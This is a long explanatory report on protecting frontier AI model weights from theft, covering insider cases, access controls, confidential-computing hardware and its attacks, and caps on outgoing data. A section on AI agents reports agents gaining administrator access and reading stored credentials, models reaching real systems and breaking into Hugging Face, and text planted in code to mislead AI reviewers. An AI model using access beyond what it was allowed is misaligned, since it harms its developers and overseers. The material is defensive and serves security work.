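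*The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest account. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. A second device allegedly turned up in an unattended bag on 5 October. According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, where people discussed confidential technical, commercial and strategic matters. OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to identify the device and who had planted it. It is not publicly known what led the company to look behind the television, or how long the recorder had been there.

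Prosecutors have not accused Alfozan of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, and they have suggested no motive. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and nobody has said publicly whether investigators have been able to read them. OpenAI said no weights, source code or customer data had been taken. Prosecutors cited Alfozan's one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October when they asked the court to keep the case secret until his arrest. The ticket gave them reason to fear he would leave, but it is little evidence of why anyone would have planted a recorder. No plea had been reported by 14 October, and his lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character".

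Under this charge, prosecutors do not need to show that the recorder captured a trade secret, that the secret had value or that anyone passed it on. This helps them because the recorder's contents may stay unreadable. The FBI's counterintelligence interest suggests that the government suspects more than it has charged, but that interest is not evidence of further wrongdoing.

The arrest came nine days after the recorder was discovered, while Google needed far longer to uncover Ding's uploads. A recorder in a room is suspicious and gives investigators a physical object to examine, whereas an upload by an employee who is allowed to read the file looks much like ordinary work. But a recorder also gets around most of the controls that protect files, because someone who overhears an explanation of a new training method may not need to open any documents.

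### Recruitment and suspicion

OpenAI had been warning its staff about spies before the arrest. According to the Wall Street Journal article, which Mint republished, the company told employees in training sessions that outsiders might offer them money, listen to them in cafes or try to seduce them. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. The company also tells employees to wipe their whiteboards and avoid wearing its logo outside the office. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

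These accounts show what the companies fear, but not how often spies approach AI staff. Randy Watt, who runs a security consultancy, told the Journal that for every person caught there are half a dozen others. He offered no data, and his firm sells security assessments. The best-documented recruitment of an employee at a large technology company happened outside AI. Prosecutors said Ahmad Abouammo, who worked at Twitter, passed private information about critics of the Saudi government to Saudi Arabia in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted him in 2022, and he was sentenced to 42 months.

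Ding's recruitment was more ordinary. Less than a month after his first upload, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Staff trained to recognise spies may still miss a colleague who is looking for a better job.

Several officials in the Trump administration have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security weakness. This puts many people under suspicion, because China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Ding argued that prosecutors had removed potential jurors of Chinese descent because of their race. Chhabria rejected the claim and accepted the prosecution's other reasons for removing them, as MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026) reports.

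Inaccurate accounts of the cases can add to the suspicion. When the Justice Department announced Ding's conviction, it described the theft as being on behalf of China's government. Even after Chhabria had found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, the Journal wrote in October that he had given the material to China.

Nationality is also a poor way to identify thieves. Suppose a company employs 2,000 people from a country it distrusts, and two of them are spies. Restricting all 2,000 treats 1,998 innocent people as suspects and does nothing about disloyal employees from anywhere else. Some of the 1,998 may leave and legally take what they know to a competitor.

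Checks on conduct are more promising. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells tools for detecting insider threats, told the Journal that employers tend to verify people's identity and then trust their conduct, so they miss threats that develop later. Ding fits this description. He had worked at Google for three years before his first known upload. After that he did several things Google could have investigated without knowing where he was born: he copied documents in bulk to a private account, joined one company and founded another without telling Google, and had a colleague scan his badge.

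## Access controls inside an AI developer

Linwei Ding could copy Google's chip designs because his job required him to read them. But a researcher who works with a model only needs to run it, which is possible without anyone seeing the weights. A developer can therefore let its staff use a model while making it very hard for them to copy it.

### One request, step by step

Anthropic has described some of the controls that would apply to a researcher who needs to run experiments on an unreleased model's weights to study its inner workings. RAND's 2024 benchmarks cover the rest.

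The researcher first proves their identity with a hardware security key, a small device that works only with the company's real login page. Codes sent by text message or app are weaker, and RAND cites a phishing service, reportedly rented out for $400 a month, that can get around them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that only laptops it manages can log in to systems that hold weights, and that sensitive operations must come from approved network locations. Someone who steals a login and uses it from their own computer at home fails both checks. People using privileged accounts must also log in again every hour.

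The system then checks whether the researcher's job requires this access. Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access needed for their current work. Most employees only need to send the model text and read its answers. For SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with capped output, at most 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. All of these permissions would be temporary.

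A second person must also approve the request. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report on its security measures, the researcher gives a reason, someone else authorises the request when it is made, and the permission then expires automatically. A thief who controls one employee's account still has to get past another person. RAND's SL3 benchmark adds a review by security staff, which may be slow.

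RAND recommends that all authorised users, including approved researchers, work through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy, instead of receiving the weight file. It proposes three designs for this interface.

One design lets researchers use the model only through functions that the security team has checked. For everyday use, they send text and receive text. For fine-tuning, they can feed numbers into the model and read the results of its last layer, or send error signals back through it. A small oversight can defeat this design. For example, if one of the functions returns a single weight, a program can call it repeatedly until it has the whole model.

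Researchers can instead run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out. One of RAND's example limits is 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year, so copying out a one-terabyte model would take almost 300 years. Another, far looser example allows each of 50 researchers a gigabyte a month. If all 50 conspired, they could take the whole model in 20 months, or a compressed copy sooner.

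RAND's third design is an isolated room. Engineers can run anything and see any output inside it, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. A thief could take only what they could memorize or carry out on paper.

According to RAND, many existing tools meet none of these conditions, because they give users full access to the weights. These tools include popular software for studying a model's inner workings. To do such a study, the researcher would have to work on the capped server or in the isolated room, or wait for engineers to rebuild the software.

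Each step leaves a record of who asked, who approved and what ran. To keep an intruder from erasing these records, RAND's benchmarks call for logs that nobody can edit and, at SL4, a one-way link to a separate network. Logs do little to stop a theft if nobody reviews them, as the Ding case showed, so staff check samples by hand and software looks for unusual activity, such as a jump in outgoing data.

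### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every copy of the weights needs all of these controls, because a thief will look for the copy with the weakest. Researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that plans for the highest security level. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows weights only on servers, and SL3 allows them only in a few centrally managed places.

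The number of people with access matters because any of them could steal the model, lose a login or come under pressure. RAND's experts estimated that an OC3 attacker, such as a crime syndicate, would have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding through bribery at an average technology company.

The risk of theft grows with the number of people who can each take the weights alone. If there are *n* such people, and each has an independent probability *p* per year of stealing the weights or of losing control of their account to someone who will, the probability of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When this probability is small, it is close to *np*, so halving the number of people roughly halves it.

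With two-person approval, a theft requires at least two compromised people in the group. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), or roughly (*np*)²/2 for small risks. Halving the group now cuts the risk to about a quarter. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, but one in a thousand gives these yearly risks:

| People with access | One person can act alone | Two people must agree |
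|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Both sides have a case. Cutting access from a hundred people to twenty reduces the risk if the rules stay the same, but requiring a second approval for all hundred is safer than letting twenty act alone.

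That comparison assumes that compromises are independent, so that one person's compromise makes another's no more likely. In practice, a single software flaw may expose every employee's laptop at once, and a spy who has recruited one researcher can ask for an introduction to a colleague. If a corrupt researcher has a one in ten chance of persuading somebody to collude, the yearly risk in a group of 100 is about 1 per cent, twice the figure in the table.

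Routine approval is worse. An approver who has seen hundreds of honest requests may stop reading them. If approvers let through 95 per cent of dishonest requests, the risk for the same group rises to 9 per cent, almost as high as with no second person. Some people may also approve requests as a favour. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge for him might have approved his requests too.

Developers can make both failures less likely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft standard, repeats US government guidance to consider rotating the people who approve requests, so that a corrupt pair cannot count on working together. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The standard also suggests splitting cryptographic keys between people, so that the computer enforces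 the two-person rule and no manager can waive it.

### RAND's measures from SL3 to SL5

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | A few central locations, on machines that run nothing less secure | Physically separate systems, with hardware limits on outgoing data | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot release the weights |
| Access | Restricted interfaces; two people approve changes to sensitive code | Simple, special-purpose hardware at every outside connection; changes to the interface wait at least 24 hours | Nobody works with the system alone |
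| Staff | Background checks for all; screening every six months for people with access | Closer monitoring of people with access, plus occasional integrity tests | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for people with access |
| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5 per cent of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people | A further team that hunts for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

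RAND counts a layer as independent only if it should hold after all the others have failed. The number of independent layers rises because a leading intelligence agency may know of many unfixed software flaws and can use several in one operation.

A developer can reach SL3 mostly with existing products and a lot of engineering work. In 2024, RAND found several gaps in the tools needed for SL4. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in hardware while a program uses it, was not ready for production on AI chips. Popular machine-learning software depends on so much outside code that it would probably fail a strict security review, so a developer would have to put great effort into securing it or write a replacement. RAND also doubted that standard cloud services could isolate the weights well enough.

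Banks and other organisations already use hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that work with a secret key without revealing it. SL5 requires a version that holds a whole model and allows only inference and fine-tuning. RAND proposes this device but could not find an existing one. It also expects developers to need help from national security agencies, for instance in choosing trustworthy suppliers of hardware and software.

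By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues had turned some of these ideas into a more detailed plan, but they still found commercial AI chips inadequate. Their draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Researchers cannot run commands interactively in the enclaves. Other experiments run under looser rules elsewhere on a network with no outside connections. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and says that construction and hardware orders must start years in advance.

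### Watching for insiders

Access controls limit what a disloyal employee can do, and an insider-risk programme can help the developer identify that employee. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, developers train staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and tell them that the company monitors access to the weights. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of convicted employees, which found that colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. That figure covers only people who were caught, and colleagues may notice much less about those who are not.

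Thiergart and colleagues recommend that security, legal and personnel staff work on such warnings together. A quarrel with a manager, a large download and a request for new permissions may mean little separately, but someone who sees all three can suspend the employee's access while they investigate. Combining personnel files with computer logs intrudes on employees' privacy, so under the standard, lawyers are involved from the start.

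Thiergart argued in 2025 that US security clearances are hard to use in the AI industry because they take too long and too many of its technical staff are not US citizens. The 2026 draft standard instead sorts staff into five levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough, and suggests that companies may need intelligence from the government, classified contracts or new laws.

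Current protection against insiders has a large gap. Anthropic's security standard covers "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated" insider, and as of February 2026 the standard was still not meant to stop them. The researcher requesting access in the example above would be one. Two-person approval and logging still make a theft by that researcher harder, but Anthropic does not claim they would prevent it. RAND's SL3, by contrast, covers insiders in general.

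### Suppliers, cloud providers and build systems

A developer's rules protect little if a partner with the same access has weaker ones. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires every supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. Anthropic, which also sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, says partners must have controls equivalent to its own, including approval for model deployments, code review by several people and protection against their own insiders. A developer that relies on partners has to trust or check people it does not employ. RAND would reduce that dependence by keeping weights on machines not shared with other customers and, at SL4, in a separate room.

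AI developers need to limit access even for partners who don't have model weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, but took no weights. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks. This may be the same episode as the unauthorised use of Mythos that Bloomberg reported that month. A key that worked only for the assigned models and expired after each day's work would have been much less useful to the contractors.

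A partner's mistake can cause harm even when nobody steals a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because a misconfigured test environment at an outside organisation gave them internet access. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

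Build systems, which turn the code programmers write into the programs computers run, should be protected as carefully as the weights. An attacker who can alter a program that already has access to the weights does not need to request access. RAND therefore recommends that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code, with no emergency command that skips the check. The 24-hour wait at SL4 stops someone who has hijacked two accounts from proposing and approving a change overnight.

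Anthropic requires programmers to sign their changes cryptographically, and its build system checks signatures on the software it produces. These signatures show where a program came from and whether anyone has altered it since, but the original code could still be malicious, so someone has to review it.

### AI agents with credentials

Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes, and developers also let AI agents write code and run experiments. These agents need logins and keys, which they can misuse or lose to an attacker, much as employees can. In 2025, Thiergart called AI models a new type of insider threat. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets January 2027 as the target date for spotting worrying behaviour by insiders "both human and AI".

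Recent incidents justify the concern. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), AI agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI's research systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also covers a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

Least privilege applies to AI agents as well as staff. Each agent should have its own identity, so that its actions can be traced in the logs. It should have only the permissions its current task needs, and only until the task ends. It should not inherit all of its human user's permissions or be able to approve its own requests.

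Two agents are also a poor substitute for two people. If both run on the same model, a text that tricks one will probably trick the other. Thiergart and colleagues warn of attackers who plant text in code to mislead an AI reviewer. A human approver, or at least a different model, makes the second check more useful.

### What the controls cost

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would slow research or make collaboration harder, and their estimates of how burdensome these measures would be varied widely. Thiergart said that dividing information as strictly as US government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs", but gave no figures.

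The most direct evidence on the cost of such controls comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company isolated research jobs more strictly, cut standing privileges and expanded its monitoring. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, many jobs involving its upcoming model Astra were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Monitoring alone increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20 per cent. OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own models, and a hurried rebuild probably costs more than a planned one, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of protecting weights from people.

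In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of highly secure environments and run research jobs in them to see how much productivity would fall. It has published no results, but it plans to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon.

Two-person approval takes less labour. If 100 researchers each make two requests a day and each request takes five minutes to check, the approvers spend about 17 hours a day on them, the work of two full-time employees. The delay can take up more time than the checking. If each request waits an hour for review, the researchers wait a total of 200 hours a day, though they can do other work in the meantime. A good restricted interface avoids much of this delay because it lets researchers use functions the security team has already checked, instead of requesting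 access to the weights each time.

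## Hardware that keeps weights encrypted in use

A restricted interface keeps a researcher from requesting the weights, but it offers little protection against someone who controls the server it runs on. Developers can encrypt weights on disk and in transit across a network, so that someone who steals a disk or taps a cable can't read them. But a processor normally can't compute with encrypted weights, so an ordinary server decrypts the model and holds it in memory for as long as the service runs. According to *Security Model*, part of the product documentation of the AI developer Cohere, the company that supplies the machines can normally read anything in that memory. An intruder who has taken over the operating system can normally read it too.

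Confidential computing narrows this gap by running a program in a protected area that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. The weights stay encrypted everywhere else.

### From encrypted file to running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how this works. The owner encrypts the weights, which can be stored in ordinary cloud storage, and keeps the decryption key on a key server that releases it only under set rules. The owner also gives the key server a hash of the loader, the program that decrypts the weights and runs the model. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different one.

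When the server starts the loader, the hardware calculates the hash again and puts it in a signed statement called the attestation. The statement also contains a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the protected area can read. The key server checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, it encrypts the key for the weights with the public key and sends it over.

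Most of the arithmetic happens on separate chips called GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. Software in the protected area checks an attestation from the GPU and sets up shared encryption keys with it. The software then decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them with those keys and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory.

| Step | Whom the owner must trust | What could go wrong |
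|---|---|---|
| Building the loader | Its programmers, the build system and suppliers of outside code | Someone hides code that sends out the weights |
| Starting the loader and signing the attestation | The processor's maker, and anyone who can physically reach the machine | A thief with the signing key makes any program look approved |
| Releasing the key | Everyone who runs the key server or can change its rules | An administrator adds a rule that lets them decrypt the weights |
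| Sending the weights to the GPU | The GPU's maker | A flaw in the GPU's built-in software lets the host read its memory |
| Running the model | The loader's programmers again | A bug in the handling of requests exposes the weights |

The key server needs as much protection as the weights. Many owners would find it easiest to use the cloud company's key service, but then anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the protected hardware. An owner who runs the key server elsewhere avoids this risk but has to build it securely. For SL4 and SL5, RAND calls for the key to be generated and stored inside the protected hardware, which in practice means running the key server there too.

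Attestation shows which program is running, but that program may still have flaws. If the owner replaces a faulty loader but forgets to withdraw the old one's approval, an attacker can start the old version, pass the check and exploit the fault. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend that both the model's owner and the cloud company be able to inspect the loader's source code. Each can then build the loader independently and compare the results, so neither has to trust the other's build system.

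These protections don't cover copies of the weights outside the system, such as backups. Readable weights also exist before encryption unless the owner trains the model in protected hardware.

### What current chips protect

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares its hardware with others. NVIDIA, which makes the most widely used AI chips, added confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation (including the H100) and extended it in the Blackwell generation (including the B200).

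*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, 2026) explains that data must be readable in the H100 GPU's memory while the chip works on it. A hardware firewall, rather than encryption, therefore keeps the rest of the machine out. A thief would have to open the chip's packaging to get at this memory directly, with a high risk of destroying the chip.

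Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all of the roughly four million positions through which a host can normally inspect and control the GPU. With protection on, 1,042 of them still returned data. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these positions do, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving them readable matters. The team also found that some information about commands travelled unencrypted, and that timing could reveal the size of some transfers. An attacker who controls the host might learn what the GPU is doing or disrupt it, but the researchers did not extract any weights. They could not fully check the route that carries the weights, because the NVIDIA software that handles it is closed-source.

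Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations both encrypt traffic between the processor and the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that Hopper leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts them for up to eight GPUs in one server. Once the weights are loaded, these links mostly carry intermediate results, so tapping them would not directly give an attacker the model.

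Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. A two-terabyte model with a trillion weights would not fit, so its owner would have to compress it or spread it over several servers. Data usually moves quickly between servers because network hardware reads GPU memory directly. Protection blocks that route, so the data has to pass through the CPU. How much this slows a very large model is still unknown.

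### Slowdowns

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of models on the same B200 server with protection on and off. With protection on, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, produced about 3 per cent fewer tokens per second on eight GPUs and 1.5 per cent fewer on four. The loss reached 14 per cent when answers were short. Training on eight GPUs took 10 to 13 per cent longer in the recommended number format.

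Badly adapted software slows down far more. A model with eight billion weights lost 34 to 39 per cent of its speed on a single GPU with a standard serving program. The arithmetic hardly slows down, but each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In another test, protection lengthened each step of text generation from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and the added time corresponds to about 185 commands per step. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by bundling commands and letting the GPU keep working while results travel back.

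Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in reporting low figures. Academic measurements on the older H100 are somewhat higher. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found performance losses of 4 to 8 per cent, which shrank as the GPU handled longer requests or more of them at once.

A service that keeps swapping models in and out of a GPU loses much more capacity, because every swap sends weights across the encrypted link. In Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, unprotected H100s handled 45 to 70 per cent more work in this situation, so protection reduced capacity by roughly 30 to 40 per cent. A busy frontier model stays loaded, so its owner can expect a much smaller loss.

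Confidential computing has advanced since RAND's 2024 assessment. Cohere now sells a service that uses it to protect customers' prompts, and Anthropic has said it is developing confidential inference, partly to secure its weights.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on these protections. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, both worked against servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. A few weeks later TEE.fail, from the same group as WireTap, extended the approach to DDR5, the current type.

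All three attacks required physical access to the server, because the attacker has to place a device between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven said its device cost under 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail device cost under $1,000 and that there was no sign anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

The attacks exposed data that the processor was supposed to keep secret. They also exposed attestation keys, which a machine uses to sign its statements. This is worse for a model's owner, because anyone with such a key can sign a false statement that approved software is running in protected hardware. The TEE.fail researchers used stolen keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI programs without protection.

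An attacker could thus buy a machine and use its key to fool a key server that accepts any genuine processor. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights, but owners often store these less securely because they are encrypted. It is therefore safer for the key server to accept only particular machines in buildings the owner trusts. Intel points to this defence in its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, noting that operators can use certificates to show which machines they control.

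Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel did not plan to list the earlier two attacks as vulnerabilities, although it said that an integrity-checking mode on its newer server processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel kept to its position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix.

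TEE.fail was more awkward for NVIDIA because, two months earlier, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed among the company's goals that devices attached to memory connections should not be able to leak data. They excluded only "sophisticated physical attacks". The TEE.fail attack used a device that costs less than $1,000, which does not seem sophisticated. It targeted the processor's memory rather than the GPU's, but the GPU's protection depends on the processor's memory.

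AMD also considered the physical attack described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* out of scope, but it began releasing protections against it in December 2025. A software update may not be practical for TEE.fail, since The Hacker News reported that software countermeasures would probably be expensive. For SL4 and SL5, RAND recommends protected hardware that resists physical attacks. Current processors don't fully meet that standard, so an owner using them also needs guards, cameras, locked racks and checks on the people who service the machines.

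### Four kinds of attacker

Confidential computing helps most against a remote intruder. On an ordinary server, a flaw almost anywhere in the operating system can expose the weights. With confidential computing, an intruder who controls the operating system sees only encrypted data and has to attack the loader, the build system, the key server or the hardware. Each is a smaller target than the operating system, provided the owner keeps the loader simple. The intruder can also keep a copy of the encrypted file and hope to obtain the key years later.

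This technology is meant to keep out cloud administrators, but its record against them is mixed. They control the machine's start-up and settings and have plenty of time to look for flaws. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April 2026 that let a malicious cloud operator read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations. It needed no physical access and worked every time in the researchers' tests. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes another flaw, which AMD has fixed, that a malicious administrator could use to corrupt a protected program. An owner should have the key server reject machines with outdated firmware (the chips' built-in software), but that check fails against an attacker who can forge the attestation.

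Even without such a flaw, an administrator may learn something from a program's pattern of memory use. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a project in which researchers traced these patterns on Intel's TDX. AMD regards this kind of leak as a known limit of its own product and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour does not depend on secret data.

Current hardware can at best delay an attacker who can open the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes once the attacker has the equipment. The post still treats data-centre security as meaningful, because a stranger cannot easily walk into a large cloud company's building. That barrier does not stop a bribed technician who already works inside.

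The hardware does not stop authorised users from doing anything the approved software allows. A customer can still copy the model's abilities through its answers, and a researcher can still take weights that the software lets them read. But if the only approved program runs inference, even the company's chief executive cannot read the weights without getting a different program approved or changing the key server's rules. The two-person checks on code and permissions therefore matter as much here as on an ordinary server.

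### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption offers a way to protect weights without trusting the chip. It lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result without holding the key. In some schemes, for example, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encrypted version of the sum of the original numbers. A server that ran a model this way would hold no readable weights for an administrator or a device attached to its memory to steal.

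Computing on encrypted numbers is slow. An encrypted number takes up far more space than the original, and one multiplication becomes many operations on large numbers. Each calculation also adds a little random error, which the computer must periodically clear with a slow extra procedure before it spoils the result. Language models also use functions that are neither sums nor products, and common schemes can only approximate these with longer calculations. The answer comes out encrypted, so someone with the key has to decrypt it before the customer can read it.

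In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged these methods too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed. A model that uses 100 billion weights to produce a token must do about 100 billion multiplications. If encryption made this work only 1,000 times slower, a service that runs on 1,000 GPUs would need a million.

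## Limiting and checking what leaves the server

Encryption hides the weights from most people who can reach a server, but the server still has to send out answers. An intruder who controls the program that runs the model can hide pieces of the weights in those answers. The owner's main advantage is the size of the weights. A thief can send a stolen password in a single message, but has to move terabytes unnoticed to steal a large model.

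### Capping outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data, or egress limit, can cover a whole data centre as well as a researcher's server. Even an intruder who controls the machines inside the data centre then cannot send out more than the cap allows.

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which let its security systems block traffic when an unusual amount of data starts to leave. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief with deep access to its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its detection of other problems.

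Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the cap in hardware at the edge of the isolated systems that hold the weights. A physically slow connection stays slow even if nobody has noticed the attack, whereas an intruder who takes over a computer can change a limit set in software. Redwood Research's 2024 essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* also recommends putting several independent meters on the same cable, so that one hidden flaw cannot disable them all.

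A cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the total output its customers need. Redwood Research guessed that a developer's best model might write roughly as many tokens in its lifetime as it has weights. A developer that expected far more use than that would probably do better to spend more on training. Redwood estimated a 25 per cent chance that caps could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

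The main uncertainty was how much data the server sends out in answers relative to the size of the model's weights, and this ratio can be much higher than Redwood Research hoped. On the service that Rinberg and colleagues imagined, a day's traffic is as large as the whole model, so a cap high enough to allow all of that traffic does little by itself to prevent theft.

### How long a theft would take

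*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* gives a simple formula for the length of a theft:

days = (model size × compressed fraction) ÷ (daily data per account × number of accounts × usable share)

In this scenario, the thief controls the server but cannot physically remove a disk. They also have customer accounts that receive the model's answers. The usable share is the fraction of the data in those answers that can carry stolen material.

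The paper's example is a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 28.8 trillion bits. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, which is 240,000 bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data to carry stolen bits, so 4.8 billion stolen bits leave each day. Stealing the whole model takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing it first to one thirty-second of its size reduces this to about 188 days.

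The paper also assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, so the probability that a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed is 0.999^*T*. That is about 0.25 per cent for theft of the full model and 83 per cent for the compressed one.

Images, sound and video shorten the theft far more than compression does:

| What each account receives in a day | Data per account | Full model | Compressed to 1/32 |
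|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 bits | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 12 million bits | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 243 million bits | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion bits | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The last row is a simplified calculation, since real accounts would receive their half hour of video at different times of day. But it still gives owners a good reason to produce speech and video on separate machines. The server that holds the language model's weights then only needs to send text to those machines, so the owner can set that server's cap on outgoing data for text alone.

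### How far to trust the estimate

The weakest assumption is that the daily chance of detection is the same whether the thief uses 20 busy accounts or 200,000. The model ignores the effect of the thief's activity on detection, a limitation stated in the paper. If the daily risk instead rose in proportion to the number of accounts, doubling the accounts would halve the length of the theft but double the risk each day, so the thief would finish sooner without being less likely to be caught. The daily risk of 0.1 per cent is also a guess. At 1 per cent, the chance of completing the compressed theft unnoticed falls from 83 to about 15 per cent.

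The compression figure goes beyond what the experiments support. Compressing a model to one thirty-second of its original size leaves half a bit per weight, which the paper calls extreme. The researchers compressed two small models, trained them further to repair the damage, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5 per cent before compression, 54.9 at 1.15 bits per weight, and only 48.4 at 0.58 bits.

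A model with seven billion weights did worse, although it also got much less repair training. Its score fell from 70.5 per cent to 65.5 at three bits per weight and to 48.5 at one and a half. There is some evidence that larger models compress better. A model with 70 billion weights could shrink to a tenth of a bit per weight with little numerical error, but the researchers did not test whether it still gave good answers.

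At 1.15 bits per weight, the text-only theft would take about 430 days and have a 65 per cent chance of going unnoticed. At three bits, it would take about 1,130 days and have a 32 per cent chance. Compression therefore still helps the thief a great deal, but less than one would expect from the headline figure.

The number of accounts and the usable share are both upper limits. The researchers assumed 100 million daily users and thought a thief could run at most 200,000 accounts, 0.2 per cent of that number, without attracting attention. But ten pages a day is very little for an account that runs a coding agent. An account that receives a million tokens a day gets about 150 times as much text, so some 1,300 such accounts would receive as much as 200,000 ordinary ones.

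The paper also tested ways to slow the thief down. Training a model so that its weights compress less well made them only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Another method regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. The paper found an easy way to realign one layer, but realigning a whole model was much harder. Its preferred measure is a watermark, which helps only after the theft.

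### Smaller answers and tighter caps

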